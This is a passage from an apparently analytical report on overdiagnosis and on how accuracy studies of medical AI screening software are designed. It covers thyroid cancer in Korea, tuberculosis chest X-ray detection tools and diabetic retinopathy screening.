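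In 2014 Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, and the press took up the issue. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, used national insurance records for adults aged 20 and over. Incidence rose from 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 by 2015, while deaths stayed at about one per 100,000. The fall is even harder to reconcile with a real epidemic, because no cause of cancer is likely to disappear from a population in three years, whereas people can stop having scans in that time.

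Kang and colleagues also found that in 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, but the poorest fifth had a slightly higher death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose, richer people had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths. Wealth seems to have led to more scans and more thyroid diagnoses without lowering the risk of death by a similar amount.

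About 93% of people with a new diagnosis had surgery. Each year, the number of patients whose vocal cords or calcium-controlling glands were still damaged more than a month after surgery equalled 14% to 21% of new diagnoses. People who have their whole thyroid removed also take replacement hormone for life.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence against this account in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. They followed 434,228 patients and calculated the death rate from thyroid cancer by year of diagnosis. The rate fell from 1.94 per 1,000 person-years for patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for 2013, then rose to 2.70 for 2018. They worry that doctors have begun to miss dangerous cancers.

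Kim and colleagues' rate counts deaths among diagnosed patients, so it rises when fewer harmless cases are diagnosed. Diagnoses fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015. Even if the number of deaths had stayed the same, that fall would have raised the rate from 0.76 to about 1.4. Some of the remaining rise probably comes from short follow-up. The study ended in 2019, so it tracked patients diagnosed in 2018 for two years at most, and early deaths weigh heavily in their rate because the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill quickly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that deaths in the general population, the figure that would show real harm, kept falling after 2014. Thyroid cancer is slow enough that deaths from missed cases could still appear later, so Korean researchers are right to keep checking.

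### What machine learning can add

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019), Welch and the dermatologist Adewole Adamson argued that software could make overdiagnosis worse. Their commentary, which presents no new data, makes two claims that apply beyond cancer, one about how developers train software and one about how much it will be used.

Training images are labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". For tissue samples, a pathologist assigns the label by judging how the cells look under a microscope. A patient wants to know whether the tumour will make her ill, and Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch's definition of clinically important cancer as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms". The labels do not record this, so a model that learns them perfectly will find harmless tumours as readily as dangerous ones.

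Pathologists also disagree on some of the diagnoses used as labels. The Pathologist describes an experiment in which 115 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. They agreed with an expert panel on 96% of invasive cancers but on only 48% of samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. Software trained on such samples would be more consistent than the pathologists, but that consistency would not make it better at predicting illness.

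Overdiagnosis can make the worse product look better in an accuracy study. Suppose a test set contains 100 cancers, of which 80 would cause harm and 20 would not. Product A finds 76 of the harmful cancers and 10 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 86%. Product B finds 74 and 18, so its sensitivity is 92%. A buyer who compares only these sensitivities will choose B, which misses more of the harmful cancers and overdiagnoses nearly twice as many people. The study cannot show this because its reference standard does not distinguish harmful cancers from harmless ones.

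A more sensitive tool can also detect smaller lesions, and the Korean figures show how many of these a population may contain. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, summarises a further concern, raised by Adamson and Welch, that faster and cheaper reading will encourage clinicians to order more tests. Welch told The ASCO Post that doctors already find thyroid nodules by chance when scanning the neck arteries for other reasons. Software that checked every scan for every abnormality would find such nodules routinely.

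A programme that finds more abnormalities can still limit overdiagnosis by choosing which ones to act on. The American College of Radiology, for example, has advised against investigating most thyroid nodules under 1.5 cm that are found by chance. A programme could set a similar size limit in its software, or raise the software's threshold for flagging small lesions.

Adamson and Welch proposed changing the labels used to train the software. A varied panel of pathologists would read each sample and sort it into one of three categories: agreement that it is cancer, agreement that it is not, and disagreement. Patients in the last group could consider a more cautious treatment. In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch add that patients with an early cancer have a better outlook when pathologists disagree about it than when all consider it obvious. The proposal would help with borderline samples,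 but pathologists can all agree that a tumour is cancer even if it will never cause harm. Korea's small thyroid tumours would probably have gone into the "cancer" category, because the argument there was about whether to look for them and remove them, not about what the slides showed.

Developers can train software on outcomes instead of a pathologist's opinion, labelling each case by whether the person later developed advanced disease or died of it. Researchers already build models that predict the course of a cancer from images, and Kim and colleagues call for software that identifies the thyroid tumours likely to progress.

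Predicting which lesions would cause harm without treatment is the better target, but the data are hard to obtain. Once a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can learn what it would have done, and surgeons remove nearly all of them. A model trained on treated patients learns to predict who does well after treatment, a group that includes people whom treatment saved and people who never needed it. Useful outcome labels have to come from untreated people, such as patients with small tumours who chose monitoring and people whose old scans show a lesion that everyone missed at the time. Such groups are small and unusual, and the labels take years to collect. Tuberculosis is one of the few diseases for which researchers have recently followed untreated people, though they did so to study the disease, not to train software.

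### How far the idea fits tuberculosis

In tuberculosis, the number of bacteria in the lungs can rise and fall, and some people who test positive recover without treatment. Diagnosing someone who would have recovered without ever feeling ill fits the definition of overdiagnosis. Unlike a tumour that never causes harm, however, the infection may spread to the person's family before they recover, so the definition for infections has to account for harm to other people.

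Counting extra diagnoses also works badly for tuberculosis, because curing infectious people prevents some later cases. A screened district may therefore end up with fewer diagnoses even if many were unnecessary. Voss and colleagues left out trials of bowel and cervical screening for a similar reason, since removing early growths prevents cancers and hides any excess diagnoses. The most direct evidence for tuberculosis comes from following people with doubtful results who did not start treatment.

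Many of those results come from Xpert Ultra. The test looks for stretches of DNA that the bacterium carries in many copies and for stretches that it carries only once. Laboratories report "trace", the weakest positive result, when the test detects only the first kind. A trace result can mean early disease or, as *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* (2026) explains, DNA left over from an old infection that treatment has cured.

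Sung, Nantale and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risk of tuberculosis among individuals with Xpert Ultra trace screening results*, screened 31,505 people in Kampala, Uganda, giving everyone the Xpert Ultra test. About 1% tested positive, and 42% of the positive results were trace. The team examined 128 people with trace results using repeat tests, sputum cultures, X-rays and CT scans, and specialists recommended immediate treatment for 45 of them. Eight others dropped out early. The team followed the remaining 75, who had no clear sign of disease, for a median of nearly two years.

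Specialists recommended treatment for 19 of the 75 during that time. Allowing for people who left the study early, the estimated two-year risk of tuberculosis was about 28%, compared with about 3% in people of similar age and sex who had tested negative. Those with a normal chest X-ray at the start had a risk of about 5%. Symptoms at the start, such as a cough, did not predict who would fall ill.

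Across both stages, specialists judged that 64 of 120 people with trace results needed treatment within two years. They may have overestimated the need for treatment, but a stricter definition based on laboratory results gave almost the same risk. The difference between normal and abnormal X-rays is probably overestimated, because the radiologists who read them could also see the CT scans, and the images influenced who received treatment. Results were similar in clinic patients. *Prevalence and Predictors of Tuberculosis in Adults and Adolescents With Sputum Trace Ultra Results* reports that clinicians judged 48% of patients with trace results to need treatment within three months, although only 20% had a positive culture at the start.

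Some apparent false positives are therefore early disease. In the low-prevalence district described earlier, more than a third of the people starting treatment would not have had tuberculosis at the time, but some of them would have developed it later.

Sung and colleagues also tested software against what later happened to these people, the comparison that outcome labels would require. Version 4 of qXR scored the first X-rays. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 77% of the people who had tuberculosis at the start or developed it within two years, and did not flag 64% of the rest. Three people with culture-confirmed tuberculosis scored below 0.1 because their lesions were under a centimetre across and showed only on CT.

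Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, studied people whom the CAD4TB software flagged but the laboratory did not confirm as having TB. In a survey of 10,986 people in Zambia and South Africa, 333 scored 70 or more out of 100 on CAD4TB. The laboratory found no TB bacteria in 254 of them. The team located and re-examined 162 of these 254 people after a median of nine months.

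Ten of the 162 had developed tuberculosis, a rate of 7.1% a year (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 13.3%). Five had a positive test at the second visit. The other five had started treatment between visits, and nobody knows whether a laboratory had confirmed their disease. Sixty-four had improved, with lower scores and no symptoms, although few had taken any tuberculosis drugs. Seventy still had very abnormal X-rays, rising scores or symptoms.

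Old disease probably explains many of the high scores, since 105 of the 162 people said they had previously had tuberculosis, which can scar the lungs permanently. Others had different conditions, such as an enlarged heart. But a programme cannot ignore people with a history of tuberculosis, because eight of the ten new cases were among them.

The two studies allow a rough comparison of what treating everyone would involve. The last column is based on the optimistic assumption that treatment would prevent every case.

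| Group not treated at the start | Risk of tuberculosis | People treated per case prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Trace result, Uganda | 28% in two years | 4 |
| Trace result and normal X-ray, Uganda | 5% in two years | 20 |
| High software score, no bacteria found, Zambia and South Africa | 7% in one year | 15 |

Treating four people to prevent one case of tuberculosis is easy to defend. The drugs can have serious side effects, and patients lose time and money over several months, but the disease can kill, and about a quarter of people who develop it never receive a diagnosis or start treatment. Sung and colleagues' data support their recommendation to treat most people who have both a trace result and an abnormal X-ray.

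The case for treating people on a high score alone is much weaker. Fourteen of every 15 would get no benefit from the drugs within the first year. Preventing onward transmission adds little to the case, because people with no detectable bacteria in their sputum are unlikely to infect others unless the disease progresses. Ruperez and colleagues suggest a follow-up visit with another X-ray, which would catch many of those who progress and spare the rest from treatment.

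The research team could not re-examine about a third of the people it looked for at follow-up, mostly because they had moved or were never at home, and a routine programme would probably lose more. Where residents move often, as in Tondo, a clinician may reasonably treat a patient she would monitor elsewhere. Programmes should report patients treated without confirmation separately from confirmed cases. Otherwise a programme that treats people who only have old scars will appear to find more tuberculosis than one that waits for a laboratory result.

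## Accuracy studies on stored images

Researchers commonly use stored images to measure a tool's sensitivity and specificity, which they need to forecast missed cases and false alarms. They collect X-rays from people whose diagnoses they already know, run the software on the images and compare its scores with the diagnoses. This puts no patient at risk and lets researchers test a dozen products on the same X-rays.

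The results depend on which X-rays go into the archive and on how the researchers established the diagnosis. Two evaluations of version 7 of CAD4TB, the software used in the Manila project, produced very different results. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) used images mainly from hospitals. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) used images from five research projects that had screened people in South African communities.

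| CAD4TB version 7 | Thailand | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,012 | 1,439 |
| Share with tuberculosis | 58% | 35% |
| Reference standard | Majority of three radiologists | Sputum tests |
| People with HIV | Excluded | 25% |
| Area under the curve | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 50 | 91% | 62% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 50 | 93% | 90% |

At the same threshold, the software flagged nine in ten of the Thai cases and six in ten of the South African ones. The choice of participants and reference standard probably explains most of the gap.

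### Choosing the people

Scott and colleagues' five projects screened 52,474 people and found 530 with tuberculosis. Because so few of them had the disease, the researchers used a case-control design. They took the 501 cases with usable data and randomly picked about two people without tuberculosis for each.

Accuracy studies on stored images measure sensitivity precisely at low cost. But the researchers decide what share of the sample is ill, so the sample's positive predictive value does not apply to a real programme. The Thai report gives a positive predictive value of 93.5% at its best threshold. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 5%.

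The choice of controls can distort specificity too. The South African projects collected sputum only from people with symptoms, an abnormal X-ray or a risk factor such as HIV. The study left out the other 31,704 people, who had none of these and most of whom would probably have had low scores. At its most sensitive setting, the software wrongly flagged 55% of the controls, a specificity of 45%. If it had flagged 30% of the people left out, its specificity among everyone screened would have been about 60%. The 30% is an assumption, but the true share is probably well below 55%. Sensitivity would probably have been lower as well, because some of the people left out may have had undetected tuberculosis.

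Other archives have the same gap. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, which used images from South Africa's national survey, left out people without symptoms whose X-rays were clear. In Ho Chi Minh City, a screening project X-rayed 30,135 people but tested the sputum of only 3,231, mainly those whose X-rays a radiologist thought looked like tuberculosis. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, built an archive from 2,708 of those tested. They warn against using it to set a programme's threshold or to judge a product against WHO's target for a triage test.

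Exclusions can also make software look better than it is. The Thai college left out people with HIV, people with certain other lung infections, and images spoiled by movement or poor positioning. A mobile team in a rural district will meet all of these. Nguyen and colleagues warn similarly about archives that developers assembled themselves or that contain an unusually high share of ill people.

### Deciding who has the disease

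The Thai study counted a person as having tuberculosis if at least two of three radiologists thought the X-ray showed it. This measures how well the software agrees with radiologists, not how well it detects tuberculosis. In the South African study, an expert reader saw nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 72 of the 501 people with a positive sputum test. A panel of radiologists would probably have classed most of those 72 as healthy, and clearing them would have raised the software's measured specificity.

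Sputum tests are a better standard, though their results can differ. Of the 501 South African cases, 247 were positive on both Xpert Ultra and culture, 158 on Xpert Ultra alone and 96 on culture alone. Scott and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter definitions of a case and found no significant change in the area under the curve. This is reassuring about the choice between the two tests, but people who have tuberculosis without detectable bacteria in their sputum are classed as healthy under all these definitions.

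### Spectrum effects

Suppose software flags 95% of people with advanced tuberculosis and 60% of people with early disease. In a hospital archive where 90% of the cases are advanced, its sensitivity will be 91.5%. In a village where 40% of the cases are advanced, the same software's sensitivity will be 74%. Specificity also depends on who is tested, because lung scars cause more false alarms where many people have had tuberculosis before.

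Scott and colleagues found several of these differences. The area under the curve was 0.79 for people without symptoms, who accounted for more than half of the cases, and 0.85 for people with symptoms. It was also lower for people with HIV (0.76, against 0.85 for people without), people over 55 (0.76 against 0.85) and people who had had tuberculosis before (0.77 against 0.84). Older people and people with HIV are also more likely to die of tuberculosis, so missing a case in these groups does more harm.

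A study described as screening may cover people who are already ill. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) used 1,890 images from a project that went looking for cases. But 91.5% of the people had at least one symptom, and 15.3% had tuberculosis, a prevalence within the range WHO expects in triage, so the results are a poor guide to how the product would perform in people who feel well.

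### Comparing software with human readers

A programme that already uses human readers needs to know whether the software performs worse than those readers. In the South African study, an expert who counted any abnormality had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 49.8%. At almost the same sensitivity, the software had a specificity of 54.1%. When the expert counted only signs of active tuberculosis, sensitivity was 70.7% and specificity 63.5%. At a threshold of 24, the software did better on both, with 76.2% and 70.6%. Much of its poor specificity therefore seems to come from the limits of chest X-rays, since an expert looking at the same images did no better.

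In the Thai study, the software's specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity of 90.2% was 94.4%, almost the same as the radiologists' 94.1%. But the radiologists' majority view was also the reference standard, so the study could not have identified any case where the software was right and the majority wrong.

### Keeping test images from developers

Software can do well on images from its own training data and badly on new ones. A developer with access to the test images could also try many versions and release the one with the best result. Choosing a threshold on the test images is a milder form of the same problem. The Thai college did this when it picked 46 as the best threshold, and in its report it warns programmes to calibrate that figure locally before adopting it.

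Two organisations keep archives closed to developers for this reason. FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, holds almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five of WHO's world regions (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024, *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis*). FIND tests products on a secure platform that developers cannot enter during an evaluation. The Stop TB Partnership, which funds projects to find people with tuberculosis, holds another 30,957 X-rays from four of those regions. Arentz and Ruhwald do not give the number of images from each site or the patients' characteristics, so a ministry cannot tell from their description how closely FIND's archive resembles its own population.

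### The evidence behind WHO's 2021 decision

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes the evidence its guideline panel considered before WHO recommended CAD. The panel accepted only independent evaluations on images that developers had not been able to use. Three evaluations met this standard, and all tested the same three products: CAD4TB version 6, Lunit's Insight CXR and qXR version 2. These were the only products that had a CE mark, required for sale in Europe, by January 2020. The panel did not know which results belonged to which brand.

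The evaluators set each product at the threshold where it caught 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. Fixing the sensitivity makes products easier to compare, because a manufacturer could otherwise choose a threshold that favoured sensitivity or specificity. But it gives each product an advantage it would not have in a new programme, because finding the 90% threshold requires knowing who is ill. In Scott and colleagues' data, that threshold was 5, while the developer's was 50. A programme using the developer's threshold would have missed 190 of the 501 cases.

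WHO's analysts could not combine the figures into a single estimate for methodological reasons, so the panel saw one range for the software and another for human readers. The ranges overlapped substantially, and the panel concluded that accuracy differed little. Overlapping ranges are weak evidence for that conclusion. If software had a specificity of 30%, 45% and 60% in three places, and human readers had 40%, 55% and 70%, the ranges would overlap for most of their length, yet the readers would be ten percentage points better in every place. The differences between software and readers within each study would have been more informative.

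Some panel members thought the comparison might be unfair to the software, because in many places general practitioners read the X-rays, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. This is plausible, but the evaluations did not test it. The panel also had no data on how well software distinguishes tuberculosis from other lung conditions. A human reader may notice possible lung cancer while looking for tuberculosis, but a study that measures only tuberculosis detection does not count this.

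### The 2025 evaluation

All three products soon had newer versions and many competitors. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for testing on FIND's platform. An advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025, and six products met WHO's standard for screening people aged 15 and over. This account comes from *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of WHO's announcement published by EATG, a European HIV group. WHO's full policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes FIND's report, with separate results for community screening and health facilities. A ministry should use the results for the setting where it plans to screen, because a list of approved products does not show how they compare there.

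Accuracy can differ widely between products. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults. All had come to clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam with a cough lasting at least two weeks. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Insight CXR also reached 70%, WHO's minimum for a triage test. If 150 of 1,000 such patients had tuberculosis, the best and worst products would each detect 135 of them, but the best would send 360 people for a confirmatory test and the worst 722.

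Accuracy also varied by country and by patient group. Setting a separate threshold for each population narrowed the differences, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people with a history of tuberculosis. Separate thresholds can correct for one group's scores all being slightly higher or lower than another's, but not for too much overlap between the scores of ill and healthy people, because any threshold that catches 90% of the ill will then also flag many of the healthy. About one in five of the patients had a history of tuberculosis, so this problem affects a large share of a clinic's work.

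### Community screening in South Africa

At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB had a specificity of 44.9% in Scott and colleagues' community study, compared with 73.5% in the seven-country clinic study. Part of the difference probably comes from milder disease, and part from how Scott and colleagues chose their controls. The community study's figure is below both the 70% in WHO's older target and the 60% minimum for a sensitive screening test in WHO's August 2025 targets.

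The cases that the software misses may be less infectious. Scott and colleagues had full test results for 131 people with tuberculosis, and classed 44 of them as probably infectious because they had bacteria visible under a microscope, coughed out live bacteria or had cavities in their lungs. The software flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5, and 41 at a threshold of 17. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because cavities show on X-rays, making those cases easier for the software to find.

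The researchers also modelled the cost of screening 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis. They assumed that Xpert Ultra would miss about a third of the cases even if everyone took the test.

| Strategy | Xpert Ultra tests | Cases found | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert Ultra for everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $4,698 |
| Software first, threshold 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $3,745 |
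| Software first, threshold 24 | 2,987 | 50 | $2,940 |
| Software first, threshold 50 | 1,082 | 40 | $2,207 |

The strategy with the lowest cost per case also misses the most people. Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 would find nine more cases at about $8,300 each. The model leaves out the infections that early treatment would prevent, so it probably undervalues finding those nine cases.

### Testing a new version on old images

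Stored images are well suited to checking software updates, since researchers can run the old and new versions on the same images within days. When Codlin, Vo and colleagues did this for Lunit's product, the area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.78, mostly because the new version did better in people who had had tuberculosis before. But with each version set to catch 90% of cases, specificity was 45.8% for the old version and 43.2% for the new, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement was at lower sensitivities than a screening programme would normally choose, so the higher area under the curve may bring no benefit in practice.

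Old archives can also hide a real improvement in newer software. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* criticises a South African study that tested version 7 of CAD4TB on data from a project where staff had collected sputum only if an older version's score was high enough. Nobody had tested the sputum of people whom only the new version would have flagged, so any cases among them were missing from the data, which is a form of verification bias.

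### After the score

In an archive study, the software's score does not affect anyone's care. Researchers can count how many X-rays the software classified correctly, but they cannot learn whether a nurse would have acted on the score, whether the person would have returned to give sputum, or whether treatment would have started early enough to help. They also cannot learn how often staff would overrule the software, which some of the Manila team distrusted. The archive also leaves out people who never came for an X-ray.

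## Accuracy studies in clinics and communities

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in archive studies by testing software prospectively. They enrol people as they arrive at a clinic or a tent, take the pictures under ordinary conditions, and give the reference standard to as many people as they can, though some who need a sputum test cannot produce a sample. The pictures are often worse than those in an archive because staff with a few days' training take them on whatever camera or phone the programme owns, and some of the people have cataracts or cannot keep still.

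Even in a prospective study, the accuracy figures depend heavily on how researchers treat people whose images are unreadable and people who never take the confirmatory test. Excluding these people can make the figures misleading.

### Images that nobody can read

Suppose a team photographs the eyes of 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have referable retinopathy, meaning disease bad enough to need a specialist. The photographs of 120 people are too poor to read, and 20 of those people have referable disease. Among the other 880, the software flags 72 of the 80 with referable disease and clears 720 of the 800 without it.

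| What the study does with the 120 | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 90% | 90% | 152 |
| Counts them as sent home | 72% | 91% | 152 |
| Counts them as referred | 92% | 80% | 272 |

The first row does not match any real programme, because a clinic has to decide what to do with the 120 people whose images were unreadable. Most studies of retinal software in poorer countries left such images out, according to the scoping review *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*. Researchers should keep everyone who came to be photographed in the denominator and classify each unreadable image by what the programme will do next. If the programme refers these people, they count as positives, and the eye clinic has more patients to see. If it sends them home, any who have the disease count as missed cases.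 If the programme has not yet chosen a rule, the study can publish results under both.

The example assumes that people with retinopathy are nearly twice as likely as others to have an unreadable photograph. The true ratio will vary, but retinopathy and unreadable photographs probably go together, because older people have more cataracts and have often had diabetes for longer. The overall share of 12% with unreadable photographs is realistic. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* covered 587 people in Dominica, and the field grader could not read the photographs of at least one eye in 12.2% of them and of both eyes in 8.8%.

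Software also has to recognise unreadable images. Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021) report in *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* that their group's software, run without a quality check on photographs from Nigeria, returned "negative" for a badly blurred image, one taken at the wrong angle, and one that did not show a cervix. A woman given such a result would be reassured even though her cervix had not been assessed.

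### People who never take the confirmatory test

The Ugandan study by Sung and colleagues shows how much a sensitivity figure can depend on people nobody tested. Its teams set up tents near health centres, markets and transit hubs, X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, and scored the images from 0 to 1 with qXR version 3.2. For most of the study they asked for sputum from anyone who scored 0.1 or more (the threshold was higher in the first five months). The 43,886 people (83%) who scored lower gave no sputum.

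The team could find tuberculosis only in people the software had already flagged, so an analysis that ignored everyone else would give the software a sensitivity of 100% at a threshold of 0.1. To correct for this verification bias, Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of the low scorers had tuberculosis.

The team found 382 people with a positive Xpert Ultra test. If 0.1% of the 43,886 low scorers would also have tested positive, the software missed about 44 people and its sensitivity was about 90%. If 0.3% would have, it missed about 132 and its sensitivity was about 74%. Sung and colleagues' estimates, which allow for people who could not give sputum and use only the period when the threshold was 0.1, are 89.9% and 74.5%. The software therefore either just about reaches WHO's 90% sensitivity target for a screening test or falls about 15 points short, depending on whether one or three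 in every thousand low scorers would have tested positive.

The lower assumption has some support, since it comes from another Ugandan study that gave everyone the Xpert Ultra test. The higher one is the national prevalence, and people with nearly clear X-rays ought to have less tuberculosis than the country as a whole. However, the teams went to neighbourhoods where they expected a lot of tuberculosis, and found it in 0.7% of everyone they screened. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of cleared people, which would probably show which assumption is closer. But this would take about 5,000 tests, and the whole study produced only 7,219 valid sputum results.

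Leaving out untested people also makes specificity look too low, as it probably did in Scott and colleagues' archive. The first row below includes only people with a sputum result. Among them, 327 of the 382 cases and 2,303 of the 6,837 others scored 0.5 or more.

| People counted, at a threshold of 0.5 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with a sputum result | 86% | 66% |
| Everyone, if 0.1% of low scorers had tuberculosis | 79% | 95% |
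| Everyone, if 0.3% of low scorers had tuberculosis | 66% | 95% |

In three earlier studies of qXR version 3 that counted only people with a valid sputum result, specificity ranged from below 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. A ministry that relied on these studies would expect far more false alarms than its vans would produce, and would probably underestimate missed cases.

The analysis leaves out 799 of the 8,038 people the team asked for a sputum sample, because they gave none. If tuberculosis was as common among them as among the people who gave a sample, about 42 of them had the disease. In that case, the software flagged those people correctly, but the programme could not confirm it.

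Those who did give sputum had one test on a sample they coughed up themselves, without a culture. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* suggests how much this can miss. Researchers in South Africa followed 483 people who lived with someone with drug-resistant tuberculosis. At the start, a single ordinary sputum sample identified seven cases, and adding two or three induced samples raised the number to 23. Among people whom the software flagged but the ordinary sample did not confirm, more than 30% later received a diagnosis, either from the extra samples or during a median of 4.6 years of follow-up. This share would be lower in a general population, because people who share a home with a patient are at unusually high risk. Still, some of the software's apparent false alarms are cases that the sputum test missed.

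Sung and colleagues' evidence for separate thresholds by age and sex is more robust than their sensitivity figures, because the uncertainty about low scorers affects the results for both separate and single thresholds. Separate thresholds raised sensitivity by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points whether the researchers assumed that 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.3% of low scorers were ill. The thresholds described earlier allowed 50 tests for each extra case. If a programme allows 100, the thresholds fall to 0.11 for men under 40, 0.25 for older men, 0.28 for women under 40 and 0.44 for older women. Sensitivity is then 85.1%, against 83.5% for a single threshold with the same specificity, a difference that could be due to chance.

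Most of the benefit seems to require splitting by both age and sex. Splitting by sex alone gained less than a point, and splitting by age alone did not reliably help. The thresholds for women are uncertain. Doubling the number of tests allowed per case moves the older women's threshold from 0.89 to 0.44, and only 30 women of any age with confirmed tuberculosis scored between 0.1 and 0.89. A programme should check these thresholds on its own population before using them.

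### Software against two blood tests

A programme could also use a blood test as its first test for tuberculosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2024) compared version 7 of CAD4TB with two blood tests in the same patients. One, Xpert TB Host Response, measures the activity of a few of the patient's genes that respond to the disease. The other measures C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with almost any inflammation, and gives a result from a drop of blood in three minutes.

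The patients were 1,392 adults at primary health centres in India, the Philippines, South Africa, Uganda and Vietnam, and 303 of them had tuberculosis. Despite its title, the study tested triage, since every patient had been coughing for at least two weeks. Its reference standard was stronger than the Ugandan study's because each patient gave two or three sputum samples, induced if necessary, and those with a negative Xpert Ultra test also had cultures. With each test set to detect 90% of cases, specificity was 70.3% for CAD4TB, 65.1% for the gene test and 49.7% for CRP.

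Using the software and the gene test together, and sending anyone positive on either for a sputum test, raised specificity to 79.6%. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 of them with tuberculosis, this would require 274 sputum tests, compared with 357 for the software alone. Each approach would miss ten people with tuberculosis. But about three-quarters of the patients would need both first-line tests, and the gene test is expensive, so the saving on sputum tests may not cover its cost.

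These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because Crowder and colleagues chose every cut-off on the same patients they used to measure accuracy, and for the combination they searched many pairs of cut-offs for the best one. The combined test's sensitivity also varied by country and sex. It caught all 23 cases in India but only 18 of 29 in the Philippines, and 94.2% of cases in men but 81.4% in women. Separate cut-offs for women raised sensitivity to 90% for most of the tests, but none of those tests then met WHO's target for specificity.

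The researchers also left out 31 people whose X-rays gave no valid CAD4TB score. If 22% of them had tuberculosis, as in the rest of the sample, and a clinic sent them all home, the software's sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 88%. So unreadable images matter less here than in eye screening, at least when trained research staff run the clinic. More patients, 274 of the 1,666 eligible, are missing from the results because they lacked one of the tests or a clear reference result.

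### Retinal photographs in Thailand and India

Influential early field evidence on retinal software came from Thailand. A 2026 review in the trade journal Retinal Physician describes a prospective study, published in 2022, in which software was as accurate as retina specialists while screening patients in real time at several sites. The review also reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality, and that bad lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted clinic routines hindered screening. At the 39% rejection rate, specialist-level accuracy applied to only about six images in ten.

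*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a test in India on images much harder to grade than those used to train the software. Its developers in Singapore had trained it on photographs that hospital experts took with fixed cameras, after drops had widened the patients' pupils. In India, field workers went from house to house in 20 regions with a handheld camera and no drops, and photographed 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people with diabetes. The software sorted each eye as referable, not referable or unreadable. It identified 62.7% of the referable eyes, and only 29.6% of the eyes it called referable really were. It may have labelled some of the referable eyes it missed as unreadable, and a programme that refers unreadable eyes would still catch those. It also treated about a third of the unreadable eyes as readable.

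Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, first had to choose a product. They invited five companies and compared three products on 250 patients in and around Chandigarh, in northern India. Sensitivity for any retinopathy ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. One product reported retinopathy in 446 of 500 eyes, while the specialist who served as the reference standard found it in 133. A fourth product, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, dropped out after interim results showed low specificity.

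Products also differed widely in comparisons on routine images elsewhere. In one at two US veterans' centres, described in Retinal Physician, the sensitivity of seven algorithms ranged from 51% to 86%. In another, on 201,438 consecutive screening visits in London, eight products wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. Approval is therefore a poor guide to how a product will perform in a given clinic.

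Duggal and colleagues chose a product that had detected 68% of affected eyes. Its maker then spent four months changing it before the team installed it at a public health centre in Moga district, Punjab. There, an optometrist with 15 days' training photographed 343 patients without using pupil-dilating drops. Two graders who could not see the software's results read every image, and a senior retina specialist settled their disagreements.

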